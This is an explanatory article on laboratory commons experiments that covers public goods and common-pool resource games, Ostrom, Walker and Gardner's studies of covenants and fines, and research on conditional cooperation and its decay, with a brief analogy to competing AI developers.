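# Communication, punishment and cooperation in laboratory commons games, and what they imply for restraint among AI developers

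## The two games: public goods and common-pool resources

A commons game is an economic experiment in which a small group of people, playing for real money, share a fund or resource that each of them can exploit at the others' expense. Experimenters have run many such games since the 1980s to learn when people hold back for the sake of the group without an outside authority forcing them to, and whether it helps if players can talk to or fine one another. In a laboratory, experimenters can change only one rule and measure the effect, which is hard to do in a real fishery because many things change at once.

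Most of this research uses one of two games. In a public goods game, players decide how much to give to a common fund, and in a common-pool resource game, they decide how much to take from a common stock. Both are social dilemmas, which Ostrom (2005) describes as situations where everybody ends up worse off than necessary if everybody follows their short-term incentives. Companies competing to build advanced AI may face a similar dilemma, because a developer that accepts slower or more expensive work for safety bears that burden alone, while its rivals also benefit from the lower risk.

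The names of the games come from a classification of goods. Economists ask whether one person's use leaves less for others (subtractability) and how hard it is to keep people out (excludability). Bread is subtractable and easy to withhold from those who do not pay, so it is a private good. National defence is neither, and economists call it a public good. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, worked mostly on the awkward mixture of the two. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, defines a common-pool resource as one from which it is difficult to exclude users and in which each unit that one person takes is gone for the rest: a forest, a lake, a groundwater basin. (Theatres and private clubs make up the remaining combination, easy to fence off and not used up by use. Ostrom calls them toll goods.)

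### Giving: the public goods game

Each player starts with an endowment, say 20 tokens, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash. The players privately decide how many tokens to put into the fund, and they keep the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund by some factor and divides the result equally among all members of the group, including those who gave nothing. The multiplier divided by the group size is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. It is what every member gets back for each token that anyone contributes. A player therefore earns

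endowment − own contribution + MPCR × the group's total contributions.

In a public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, the multiplier is 1.6. If all four give everything, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives, each keeps her 20. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the fund holds 60 and pays 24 to each player. The three givers end with 24 each, and the fourth ends with 24 plus her own 20, or 44. She is a free rider, a player who gains from others' contributions without contributing anything herself.

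A token is worth one token to a player who keeps it. If she puts it in the fund, it returns 0.4 to her and 0.4 to each of the other three, so the group gains 0.6 and she loses 0.6. She therefore earns more by keeping her tokens whatever the others do (44 against 32 if they all give everything, 20 against 8 if none of them gives). Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. When all four players follow it, they earn 20 each, and none of them can earn more by changing her choice alone. This makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction for people who care only about their own money. Everyone would earn 12 tokens more if all four gave everything, but that is not an equilibrium, because any player could then earn more by keeping her tokens.

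The dilemma exists only when the MPCR is above one divided by the group size and below 1. At 1 or above, giving costs the giver nothing. At or below the lower limit, the fund creates no wealth, so the group has no reason to want contributions. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied the MPCR from 0.06 to 0.7 in groups of 2 to 20. Even an MPCR of 0.06 can produce a small social gain in a group of 20, because the multiplier is then 1.2.

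Researchers usually report how well a group did as its efficiency, its earnings as a share of the most it could have earned. In the example, the group with one free rider earns 116 of a possible 128 tokens, or 91 percent, but a group in which nobody gives anything still earns 62.5 percent. For this reason Alsobay and colleagues use a normalised measure, which puts universal free riding at zero and universal giving at one. On this measure, the group with one free rider reaches 75 percent. The choice of measure matters when comparing studies, because the efficiency of a fully selfish group depends on the multiplier. It is 50 percent when the multiplier is 2 and 25 percent when it is 4, though the group's members behave identically.

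### Taking: the common-pool resource game

Ostrom built the best-known common-pool resource game with her Indiana colleagues Roy Gardner and James Walker, basing it on the economist H. Scott Gordon's 1954 model of an open fishery. Their book *Rules, games, and common-pool resources* (1994) collects the experiments. Eight players each receive 10 tokens per round, or 25 in the high-endowment version. They divide the tokens between an outside option that pays a fixed 5 cents per token, like a wage, and the commons, where the return depends on what everyone puts in. After each round the players learn the group's total, but not who put in what. Sessions lasted 1 to 1.5 hours and paid $15 to $25 (Ostrom 2002, *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*).

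Each token put into the commons represents an hour of fishing, so in this game a large investment is selfish and restraint means investing little. Let x be a player's own tokens in the commons and X the group's total. The group's harvest is 23X − 0.25X² cents, and each player receives the fraction x/X of it. She also earns 5 cents on every token she keeps out. These coefficients come from EconPort's *Investment Game*, a teaching page of the Experimental Economics Center, which gives them for a version that Eva Ebenhöh tested with eight players and 25 tokens. They reproduce exactly the predictions that Ostrom reports for the Indiana game. Some other pairs of coefficients would do so too, so the percentages below are more reliable than the amounts in cents.

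Each token in the commons returns 23 − 0.25X cents, which is the harvest divided by X. The token would have earned 5 cents outside, so the net gain is 18 − 0.25X cents.

Start with the group. Its net gain is 18X − 0.25X², which peaks where one more token adds nothing, at 18 − 0.5X = 0. That gives X = 36, or 4.5 tokens per player, and a gain of 324 cents a round. (If the players can invest only whole tokens, half of them put in four and half five.)

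An extra token lowers the return on every token already in the commons, but a selfish player counts only the loss on her own. If she puts in x tokens and the other seven players put in Y in total, she gains x(18 − 0.25(Y + x)) cents, which is largest when x = 36 − Y/2. If all eight players reason this way, Y = 7x, and the only solution is x = 8. The Nash equilibrium is therefore 64 tokens in total, at which the group gains 128 cents, about 39 percent of the maximum possible.

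The gain keeps shrinking past 64 tokens, and at 72 each token in the commons earns the same 5 cents it would earn outside. Economists call this full dissipation, meaning that the players earn no more than they would without the resource.

| Tokens in the commons | Return per token there (cents) | Group's gain over the outside option (cents) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (group optimum) | 14 | 324 | 100% |
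| 64 (Nash equilibrium) | 7 | 128 | 39% |
| 72 (full dissipation) | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 (everyone invests 10) | 3 | −160 | −49% |

The group harvests 504 cents at the optimum of 36 tokens but only 448 at the equilibrium of 64, so the 28 extra tokens reduce the harvest. With the same kind of payoff and n players, the group earns 4n/(n + 1)² of the maximum gain at equilibrium, which is 89 percent for two players, 39 percent for eight and under 8 percent for fifty. This is Gordon's result for open access, where the gain from the resource disappears as more users enter.

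The last column of the table is what the Indiana researchers call net yield. It can be negative, and the 25-token groups averaged slightly below zero when they could not communicate. Percentages from the two games are not directly comparable, because zero on the normalised efficiency scale used for public goods games means that everyone behaves selfishly, while selfish play at equilibrium in the common-pool resource game still gives a net yield of 39 percent.

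Suppose the other seven players invest an average of 4.5 tokens each, 31.5 in all. A player who also invests 4.5 gains 40.5 cents over the outside option. If she has 10 tokens and invests them all, she gains about 76 cents, and the others' gains fall from 40.5 cents to about 34 each. If she has 25 tokens, her best move is to invest 20, which raises her gain to about 102 cents and cuts the others' to about 23 each. The equilibrium is eight tokens each in both the 10-token and 25-token versions, but the larger endowment makes cheating on a restrained group more profitable and more harmful. Ostrom compares the two versions to farmers who cut trees with handsaws and farmers who own chain saws.

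Another difference is that a player's best move in the common-pool resource game depends on what the others do, whereas in the public goods game it is always best to keep one's tokens out of the fund. The best investment in the commons is 20 tokens if the others are restrained, 8 if they play the equilibrium, and none if they invest 72 in total. Because players have to guess what the others will do, investments that differ from the prediction may reflect bad guesses as well as generosity or spite, so we cannot infer motives from behaviour as directly as in the public goods game.

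### One round, many rounds and a known last round

The games described so far last a single round, which experimenters call one-shot play, but most experiments repeat the game ten, twenty or more times. Under partner matching, the same people stay together, so they can build reputations and retaliate. Under stranger matching, the experimenter reshuffles the groups after every round, which lets people learn the game but gives them little chance to reward or punish anyone for past behaviour. Selfish players have a reason to appear cooperative to partners but almost none to appear so to strangers, so comparing the two helps to separate strategic cooperation from a preference for cooperating.

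When selfish players all know which round is the last, game theory predicts that nobody will cooperate in any round, just as in a game played once. This holds for partners as well as strangers, even though partners can retaliate later against a player who cheats. The argument, called backward induction, starts from the last round. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds. In round ten, players have no later rounds to consider, so nobody cooperates. In round nine, everyone can foresee this and knows that nothing they do will change it, so they again have no reason to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round.

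Real players follow only part of this logic. Ostrom describes an experiment by Dickhaut and colleagues in which an investor could send up to $10 to an anonymous trustee, the experimenter tripled the amount, and the trustee chose how much to return. The pairs knew that they would play exactly twice. Backward induction predicts that nobody sends money in either round. In the first round, all 23 investors sent money, 10 of them sent the full $10, and 20 trustees returned more than the investor had sent. The final round was closer to the prediction. Of those 20 investors, 19 sent money again, but only 7 got back more than they sent. This is a small sample from a two-person game, but it suggests that people do think about the end, though only a few steps ahead at most.

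The argument also depends on the strong assumption that every player is certain the others are purely selfish and reason the same way. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and three co-authors showed that even a small doubt about this can change the outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a selfish player thinks their partner might return cooperation, it can be in their own interest to cooperate until near the end.

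When players don't know which round is the last, backward induction has no starting point, and cooperation can be an equilibrium even among selfish players. The standard example is the grim trigger, a strategy in which everyone cooperates until somebody cheats and then everyone plays selfishly for good. In the public goods example, a cheater gains 12 tokens once (44 instead of 32) and loses 12 in every later round (20 instead of 32), so the threat deters her if she expects at least one more round on average. In the common-pool resource game, she must expect about one and a half more rounds with 10 tokens and about two and a half with 25. These are modest requirements, but never cooperating is also an equilibrium, so the theory allows cooperation without predicting it. People also don't seem to use grim triggers in practice. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that she and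 her colleagues reviewed dozens of field studies of fisheries and irrigation systems and found no group of harvesters that relied on one.

### Why talk and fines should change nothing

Suppose the experimenter lets the eight players meet before they decide. They can work out that 36 tokens is best for the group and promise to contribute accordingly. Each then returns to her own terminal and chooses in private, and nobody enforces the promise. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning communication that binds no one and leaves payoffs unchanged. A player who believes that the others will keep the agreement has the strongest motive to break it, as the 76 and 102 cents show. If she expects them to break it, she has no reason to keep it either. Talk can help selfish players settle on one of several equilibria, but the one-shot public goods game has only one, in which everybody keeps everything,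 so the prediction is the same with or without talk. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) challenge this reasoning in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. They write that political theorists often assume people cannot make credible commitments against strong temptation unless an external agent enforces them. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who held that covenants without the sword are but words.

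Peer punishment looks more promising because it changes the payoffs, but selfish players would not use it. In the Indiana version, a player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents, and a large enough fine would make cheating unprofitable. Fines came after the round's investments, however, so in the final round a selfish player who paid the fee would lose money and gain nothing. Everyone knows she won't pay it, so they invest as if the fines did not exist. By backward induction, the same holds in every earlier round.

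Even with no final round in sight, players have a reason to leave punishment to others. In the 25-token example, the cheater costs each of the other seven about 17 cents a round. If one 5-cent fee would bring her back into line for the next round, any of them would gain by paying it. But the other six would gain their 17 cents without paying, so each prefers that someone else pay. Theorists call this second-order free riding, because punishing a free rider is itself a contribution to a public good, and others can free ride on it.

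The same objection applies to players who might write their own rules and fines. Ostrom notes that designing rules also benefits everyone, whoever does the work, so the theory predicts that nobody will do it. This prediction leads to the usual policy advice that an outside authority must write and enforce the rules. Ostrom doubted this advice because she had read so many field studies of farmers and fishers who had written their own.

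## The first commons experiments with talk, fines and both

In the late 1980s Ostrom, Walker and Gardner began to test that advice in the laboratory, changing one rule at a time. They borrowed two terms from Hobbes, using "covenant" for an agreement among the players about how much each will invest and "sword" for the players' power to fine one another. Their 1992 article compares covenants alone, swords alone, and covenants backed by a sword. Their 1994 book covers the whole series, including sessions in which players wrote their own system of fines.

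### Eight players without talk or fines

The baseline sessions used the common-pool resource game described above, with 10 or 25 tokens a round. All the players had played in earlier sessions. The experimenters gave them the payoff function and look-up tables, told them the session would last no more than two hours, and ran 20 to 30 rounds. They described the choice as one between two markets, without a fishing scenario.

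In *Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1999) reports that a player with 10 tokens earned 66 cents a round at the equilibrium and 91 cents at the group optimum. With 25 tokens, the experimenters paid out only half of what the computer showed, to keep earnings in the two versions roughly similar, so the amounts were 70 and 83 cents. By the sums in the previous section, a player who broke ranks in a restrained group gained about 36 cents with 10 tokens and 62 cents with 25, but the halved payout reduced the 62 to 31. Cheating therefore paid about as well in cash in both versions. The reward for restraint was 25 cents per player per round with 10 tokens but only about 12 cents with 25.

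Groups with 10 tokens earned 37 percent of the maximum gain, close to the 39 percent that theory predicts. Groups with 25 tokens earned −3 percent, so on average they would have done slightly better to leave the resource alone. The match for the 10-token groups is partly an accident of averaging, because individual players rarely invested the predicted 8 tokens, and in many sessions nobody did so consistently. Investment rose until returns collapsed, then fell and rose again. Ostrom calls this a pulsing pattern and writes that no game-theoretic explanation exists for it or for the gap between the 10-token and 25-token groups.

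The players' own account offers a partial explanation. Ostrom reports that when the researchers questioned them afterwards, some said they invested more whenever the last round's return had been above the 5 cents a token they could earn outside the commons, and less when it had been below. Some players with 10 tokens put in all ten as soon as the return passed that mark. A group that follows this rule keeps expanding until it has 72 tokens in the commons, where the gain falls to zero, and it will often overshoot. Eight players with 10 tokens each can put in at most 80, which gives them a loss equal to 49 percent of the maximum gain. With 25 tokens each, they can lose far more. A round with 100 tokens in the commons loses the group more than twice the maximum gain, and a few such rounds are enough to bring an average below zero.

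In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with rules of thumb of this kind and had them play the same game. His agents also pulsed. With 10 tokens they ended near the equilibrium, and with 25 they ended near zero. So simple rules can produce the pattern, though each run's results depended on which rules he chose.

The published averages for the 25-token baseline differ. Ostrom's 2002 chapter gives 21 percent, while the 1999 article gives −3 percent, as do Schmitt, Swope and Walker in *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*. All three cite the 1994 book. The figures most likely average different sets of sessions or rounds, but none of the three explains the difference. Several comparisons below depend on which average one uses.

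### Covenants alone

The sessions with talk began with ten rounds of the baseline game. The experimenters then announced that the players could talk openly before each further round. The eight players left their terminals, sat facing one another, talked, and went back to decide in private. After each round they still saw only the group's total.

With 10 tokens, these groups earned close to 100 percent of the maximum. Players invested more than they had promised in 19 of 368 decisions, or 5 percent. A group of eight makes 368 decisions in only 46 rounds, so the result comes from a handful of groups. The decisions are also not independent, since group members listened and reacted to each other. Still, the same groups had just played ten rounds without talk, and groups that never talked did not come near this level however long they played.

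With 25 tokens, talk before every round brought groups to 62 percent of the maximum on average, though results varied considerably between sessions. Players broke their word in 13 percent of decisions, or about one defector per round in a group of eight. A single defector does much more damage with 25 tokens than with 10. If seven players keep to 4.5 tokens and the eighth invests whatever earns her the most, the group still earns 98 percent of the maximum in the 10-token game, but only 81 percent in the 25-token game. Part of the gap between the two versions would therefore exist even if players were equally honest in both.

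The players used the discussions to work out which total would earn the group most, to divide that total among themselves, and to complain. If they had agreed on 36 tokens and the screen showed 42, the others knew that someone had cheated but not who, so they scolded the unknown culprit by addressing the whole group. The book quotes one such remark, "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Ostrom reports that defectors tended to return to the promised level after such remarks.

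Groups that could talk only once, before a long run of rounds, had no such opportunity. With 25 tokens they earned 55 percent, compared with 73 percent for groups that talked before every round. Their members broke agreements in 25 percent of decisions, compared with 13 percent. (These figures come from the 2002 chapter, which also gives a higher average for repeated talk than the 62 percent in the 1999 article.) Even so, a single conversation helped a good deal, and the effect lasted for many rounds. Psychologists and economists have separately run experiments to find out why unenforced promises have this effect.

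Outside the laboratory, people have to arrange and attend a meeting before they can talk. Ostrom and Walker (1989), in *Communication in a Commons*, ran three sessions in which the players could talk only if enough of them volunteered money to pay for it. This created a second dilemma before the first, much like the one over who pays for punishment. In all three sessions, the problem of paying for talk made it harder either to make a plan or to deal with players who had broken one. But every group bought some talk, and the average was around 80 percent of the maximum, compared with 34 percent without talk.

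Talk also worked in these sessions because everyone who used the resource was in the room. Schmitt and colleagues later let only six of the eight players communicate. In one version the experimenters drew the other two players' investments at random, and in two others the outsiders were people in a separate room. The human outsiders responded strategically when the six held back. Members of the talking group also broke their agreements more often, since they could blame the outsiders for the excess investment. Expecting these problems, the groups found it hard to reach any agreement.

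In the original game, the outsiders' response can remove nearly all the benefit of restraint. If six players keep to 4.5 tokens each, two selfish outsiders with 25 tokens each will invest 15 apiece. Each of the six then gains about 17 cents per round over the outside option, compared with 16 cents if nobody had shown restraint, while each outsider gains 56.

### The sword alone

The experimenters tried fines only with 25 tokens, where broken promises had been most common. So that players could tell whom to fine, after every round the screen now listed what each of the eight had invested, next to a computer number unrelated to where people sat. Players also saw this list during the first ten rounds, before anyone could fine, so the power to fine was the only thing that changed when fining began.

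From then on, players could pay to fine one another after each round, at the rates given earlier, which varied between sessions. Several players could fine the same person in the same round. The fined player received a written note of the amount but did not learn who had imposed the fine. The players could not discuss any of this. The fee and the fine came out of the players' earnings and went to nobody, so every fine made the group poorer unless it led someone to invest less later.

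The players often imposed fines, although theory predicts none. They fined more when the fee was lower and when each cent of the fee bought a larger fine. Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990), in *Sanctioning by Participants in Collective Action Problems*, concluded that the standard equilibrium theory did not explain what they saw in these sessions or in the field settings they also examined.

Most fines went to the heaviest investors, but some went to the lightest. Fined players could not know who had fined them, but they could guess that it was someone who was holding back and resented those who were not. They took what the researchers called "blind revenge" on the lightest investors, the people the group most needed to encourage.

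Groups with fines alone earned 39 percent of the maximum before subtracting the costs of punishment, which wiped out the gain, according to Ostrom's 1999 article. The 2002 chapter gives more exact figures. Groups earned 21 percent before fines were introduced and 37 percent with them, but only 9 percent after subtracting fees and fines. On these figures, the groups were worse off than before they could punish.

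The fines may explain little of even the gross gain. At 37 to 39 percent, the groups had only reached what selfish players would earn at the equilibrium. Groups with 25 tokens and no fines also began far below that level and approached it in later rounds, so some of the improvement could be ordinary learning. The design's main weakness is that fining always came after ten rounds without it, so the effect of the rule is mixed with the effect of practice.

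### Covenants with a sword

In another set of sessions, players had one discussion before fining began, then played on in silence with the same kind of fines. They earned 85 percent of the maximum, and 69 percent after fees and fines (67 percent in the 2002 chapter). Groups that never talked had been left with 9 percent under the same fining rule. A plausible explanation is that the players who talked had agreed on a number of tokens, and so shared an idea of what a fine was for, though the averages alone cannot confirm this.

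Ostrom argued that people in the field rarely work with penalties a stranger has designed. So the researchers called back people who had already played both the baseline game and the game with fines, and held what they called a "constitutional convention". Each group of eight met face to face and decided whether it wanted fines, how large the fees and fines should be, and how much each member should invest. The experimenters did not enforce the investment promises.

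Four of the six groups adopted a covenant with fines, which they set at between 10 cents and a dollar. They earned 93 percent of the maximum, or 90 percent after paying for the punishment. Their members broke the agreement in 4 percent of decisions, or about once every three rounds per group. The two groups that did not agree on a covenant earned 56 percent of the maximum, and their members defected in 42 percent of decisions, or three or four people in a typical round.

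| Treatment (25 tokens each) | Share of maximum gain, Ostrom 1999 | Share of maximum gain, Ostrom 2002 | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | 21% | – |
| One talk | – | 55% | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 73% | 13% |
| Fines alone | 39% (gain lost after costs) | 37% (9% after costs) | – |
| One talk, then fines | 85% (69% after costs) | 85% (67% after costs) | – |
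| Own covenant with fines (four groups) | 93% | 93% (90% after costs) | 4% |
| No covenant adopted (two groups) | 56% | – | 42% |

### How much the comparison can bear

The large differences in the table are hard to explain away. In both versions of the averages, 25-token groups did much better with talk, rising from around zero, or from 21 percent, to somewhere between 55 and 73 percent. Fines without talk also did badly in both versions.

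The ranking in the middle of the table is much less secure. One talk plus fines beat talk before every round in the 1999 figures, by 69 percent to 62 after costs, but lost in the 2002 figures, by 67 percent to 73. There were few groups per treatment and they varied widely, so we can't tell from these sessions whether fines add anything for people who can keep meeting. Later experimenters returned to the question with many more groups. Fines do seem to help people who can meet only once, since they earned 55 percent without fines and 67 percent with them. But the people with fines could also see each other's investments, and some of the improvement may have come from knowing who had broken the agreement.

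The most impressive result came from the covenant groups, which lost 3 points of their gain to fees and fines. The groups that had one talk and then worked with the experimenter's fines lost 16 to 18. Choosing the rule may have made people respect it, as Ostrom thought. But members of the covenant groups had also played the game at least twice before and had seen how much money careless fining destroys. That experience could have produced the same saving, and the design does not separate the two explanations.

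The groups also chose for themselves whether to adopt fines. Eight people who can agree on a schedule of fines are probably more cooperative, or better at organising themselves, than eight who cannot, and they might have done well without fines. The evidence on whether the refusing groups were less cooperative to begin with is mixed. They defected far more often than groups that had talked once and had no fines, 42 percent against 25, yet earned almost exactly the same, 56 percent against 55. Six groups are too few to settle the question. Even if each of the four adopting groups outperformed both of the others, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in fifteen. A cleaner test would let every group vote, impose the fining rule on some groups regardless of their vote, and compare groups that wanted the rule and got it with groups that wanted it and did not.

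## Why people cooperate when others do, and why cooperation decays

Most of Ostrom's players kept promises that nobody enforced, and many paid to fine others although theory predicted they would not. Economists have mostly used the public goods game to study what motivates people besides money. In that game, players earn the most by keeping all their tokens, whatever the others do, so any contribution needs another explanation.

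Cárdenas and Ostrom (2004), in *What do people bring into the game*, report that people who play once put 40 to 60 percent of their endowment into the shared fund. When the game repeats and the players cannot talk, contributions start near 50 percent and sink towards zero, more slowly in longer games. In a 1994 comparison by Mark Isaac and colleagues, contributions fell from 50 percent to under 10 in ten-round games. In 40-round games, players were still giving 40 percent in round ten and fell below 10 percent only by round 40. In 60-round games, they gave 30 percent in round 40 and around 10 percent at the end.

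### What people would give if they knew what others gave

A player who gives nothing in an ordinary round may be selfish, or she may be willing to give but expect the others to keep their tokens. To tell these apart, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked each player how much she would give for each average amount the others might contribute.

They used the four-player game from the first section, played only once. Without knowing what the others had chosen, each player made an ordinary contribution and filled in a table. The table had 21 rows, one for each average amount the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each row, the player wrote how much she would give in that case.

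To make the answers cost real money, the experimenters had a participant throw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member gave the amount in her table, and the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. If the fourth player had written 5 in the row for 6, she gave 5, and the fund held 23. A selfish player should write zero in every row, because the others' contributions are already fixed when her table is used. Nobody could build a reputation, since there was no later round.

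Of the 44 students, 13 (30 percent) wrote zero in all 21 rows, and the researchers classed them as free riders. Another 22 (half) were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Six (14 percent) matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Older theories explain giving by altruism or the pleasure of giving, and *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that such motives would lead a person to write the same number in every row. Only one of the 44 students wrote the same positive number throughout, a 1 in every row.

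The conditional cooperators tended to give less than the others did. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and only 12 percent of their entries were higher than what the others gave. A player counted as a conditional cooperator if her contributions rose with the others', even if she gave only 5 tokens when everyone else gave 20.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students in Zurich and found 55 percent conditional cooperators and 23 percent free riders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 people. Because the studies had not all sorted people by the same criteria, Thöni and Volk tightened the definitions and reclassified everyone. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and hardly anyone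 gave a fixed positive amount regardless of what others gave. The exact shares vary more between studies. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, includes a Russian study that found about the same share of conditional cooperators as the Swiss one but a different mix of other types.

### How imperfect matching brings contributions down

Suppose four players each give 90 percent of what the others gave on average in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens, they give 9 in the second round, 8.1 in the third and 3.9 in the tenth, even though none of them is a free rider. If one of the four never gives anything, each of the other three sees two players giving as much as she does and one giving nothing, so the average is two-thirds of her own contribution. The three then give 6 tokens in the second round and 0.1 in the tenth. Even if they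 matched the average exactly, they would give only 0.3 in the tenth.

Fischbacher and colleagues suggested this explanation in 2001, but they had observed only a single round. Fischbacher and Gächter tested it by having the same 140 people both fill in the table and play ten ordinary rounds, with new groups in every round. In each round, players also predicted how much the others would give, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy. Contributions averaged 8 tokens in the first round and fell over time in all six sessions.

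From these data the researchers estimated how expectations change. A player's new expectation was roughly 0.57 times her old one plus 0.42 times what the others had just given. The two weights add up to almost exactly 1, so expectations do not drift downwards by themselves. They fall only because contributions fall. The researchers also averaged all the tables into one rule:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution.

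Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions. When the simulated players exactly matched what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed at 8 tokens. When the players followed their own tables, contributions fell. The decline was nearly the same until near the end when every player followed the average rule. They concluded that free riders speed up the decay but that it would happen without them.

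But the average rule includes the free riders' zeros, so the simulation with identical players still reflects their influence. Leaving out the 32 people who wrote only zeros raises the response from 0.425 to about 0.55 tokens for each token the others give. The table uses these estimates to trace the average contribution. In the three middle columns, players expect the others to repeat their contributions from the previous round.

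| Round | Everyone matches exactly | Average rule without free riders | Average rule, all 140 people | All 140 people, estimated play and expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The calculation supports the researchers' claim, because contributions still fall from 8 tokens to 2.8 without the free riders. Imperfect matching by everyone else causes more than four-fifths of the drop that occurs when free riders are included.

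The last column shows a slower, more realistic decline. It starts from an expectation of 10 tokens and uses the finding that people in the ten rounds gave more than their tables implied. They gave about 0.77 times what they expected from others, minus a quarter of a token. Together with the rule for expectations, this makes the expected amount shrink by about 11 percent a round. The result is close to a straight line through the real contributions, which runs from 7.7 tokens in the first round to 2.0 in the tenth.

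Someone who saw only the last round of such a game would think nearly everyone in it was selfish. Gächter (2007) concludes in *Conditional Cooperation* that voluntary cooperation is fragile unless people can talk, punish or sort themselves into like-minded groups.

### Preference, trust and calculation

A player who gives 10 tokens after the others gave 10 may prefer to return what others do for the group. She also needs some expectation about the next round, and may simply trust the others to give 10 again. Or she may care only about money and give now to keep them giving later. Her contribution is the same in each case, but changes to the game affect these motives differently.

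The 21-row table measures only the preference for cooperating when others do, because each row specifies what the others gave and the player doesn't have to guess. That preference is less of a fixed trait than the word "type" implies. Baader, Gächter and colleagues varied the payoffs in two-player games in which one person moves first. Second movers returned cooperation more often when cheating would have gained them less, and when it would have hurt the first mover more. In a further study each person played 64 such dilemmas, and most placed significant positive weight on the other's earnings. The figure of 50 percent conditional cooperators therefore describes one game with particular stakes, and it would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to fisheries or firms.

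Trust here means the belief that others will cooperate. Two people with identical contribution tables can behave very differently if they differ in trust. If both match exactly, one who expects 15 tokens from the others gives 15, and one who expects 2 gives 2. Researchers therefore measure trust and reciprocity separately. *The determinants of trust*, which covers large representative samples in six OECD countries, measures trust with a game like the one with investors and trustees, and reciprocity by the slope of a contribution table.

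Trust can also determine how much a group ends up giving. Four exact matchers who all expect 20 tokens will give 20 and be proved right, but the same is true if they all expect 5, or nothing. Wolff (2017) examined the tables that real participants fill in and found that they often allow several such equilibria. Since some groups could also have been stable at a higher level, the collapse to near zero needs explaining. The downward run in the table is based on averages, so a group that happens to consist of strong matchers could still hold steady.

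Calculated reciprocity doesn't require a liking for fairness. Cárdenas and Ostrom trace the idea to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who argued in 1984 that self-interested people can cooperate if they are likely to meet again. We can calculate how much trust this requires in the standard four-player example. Suppose nobody knows which round will be the last, and a player expects m more rounds on average. She thinks there is a probability p that the other three will cooperate until somebody cheats, and that otherwise all three will free ride from the start.

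If they are cooperators, the sums are those of the grim trigger: cooperating costs her 12 tokens now and gains her 12 in each later round, a net gain of 12m − 12. If they are free riders, she loses 12 tokens once and then stops giving. On balance cooperation pays if

p(12m − 12) > (1 − p) × 12,

which simplifies to p > 1/m. With one more round expected, she would have to be more than certain, so she can at best break even. With three, a belief a little above one in three is enough, and with ten, a little above one in ten. A selfish player also needs trust, but the longer the future, the less of it she needs.

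The experiments on game length suggest that players think ahead in roughly this way. In round ten of a 40-round game, people gave more than four times as much as in round ten of a ten-round game. Imperfect matching alone can't produce that difference, because a player who only reacts to the previous round ignores how many rounds remain. The games had a fixed number of rounds, though, so the calculation for an uncertain end applies to them only loosely.

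Weber, Weisel and Gächter explain in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) that selfish people have no reason to cooperate when they will not interact again, but conditional cooperators may still cooperate if they expect others to.

### Are the players just confused?

Some researchers think that much of this apparent reciprocity is a mistake. A player may wrongly believe that the amount that earns her the most depends on what the others put in. She would then write rising numbers in the table while trying only to make money. (In the common-pool resource game, she would be right.)

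Having people play with computers separates the two explanations, because a computer has no earnings to care about and no kindness to repay. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divided into the same types with computer partners as with human partners. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that around half of players behave as conditional cooperators towards computers, even after answering control questions about the rules. Fischbacher and colleagues found about the same share among people playing with people.

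The 2001 data also contain signs of error. The 13 students who wrote zero in every row still gave 2 tokens on average in their ordinary decision. Self-interest can't explain this, because each token cost the giver 0.6. If the fourth player exactly matched the average of the other three, the token raised her contribution by only a third of a token, worth 0.13 to the giver. Some of the 13 may have been generous when moving first, or they may have made mistakes.

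Another possible explanation of the decay is that confused players start by experimenting and gradually learn from their earnings that they earn more by keeping their tokens. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) tested this with 616 participants by controlling who saw their own earnings and who saw the others' contributions. Contributions fell most when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what the others gave. More than half of the participants said they mainly wanted to make as much money as possible.

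This fits poorly with the matching account, which suggests that contributions fall mainly because players learn what others contributed. But information about earnings is not fully separate from information about others' contributions. Under the usual payoff formula, a player who knows her own contribution and her earnings can work out the group's total. A disappointed conditional cooperator might do that calculation, though a confused player probably would not.

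Wang and colleagues (2024) answered the critics by arguing that confusion cannot explain cooperative behaviour. They made participants answer every question in a quiz correctly before playing, and afterwards only 2.5 percent in one study and 4 percent in another misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 percent of participants in the second study still failed the question Burton-Chellew and his co-authors had used.

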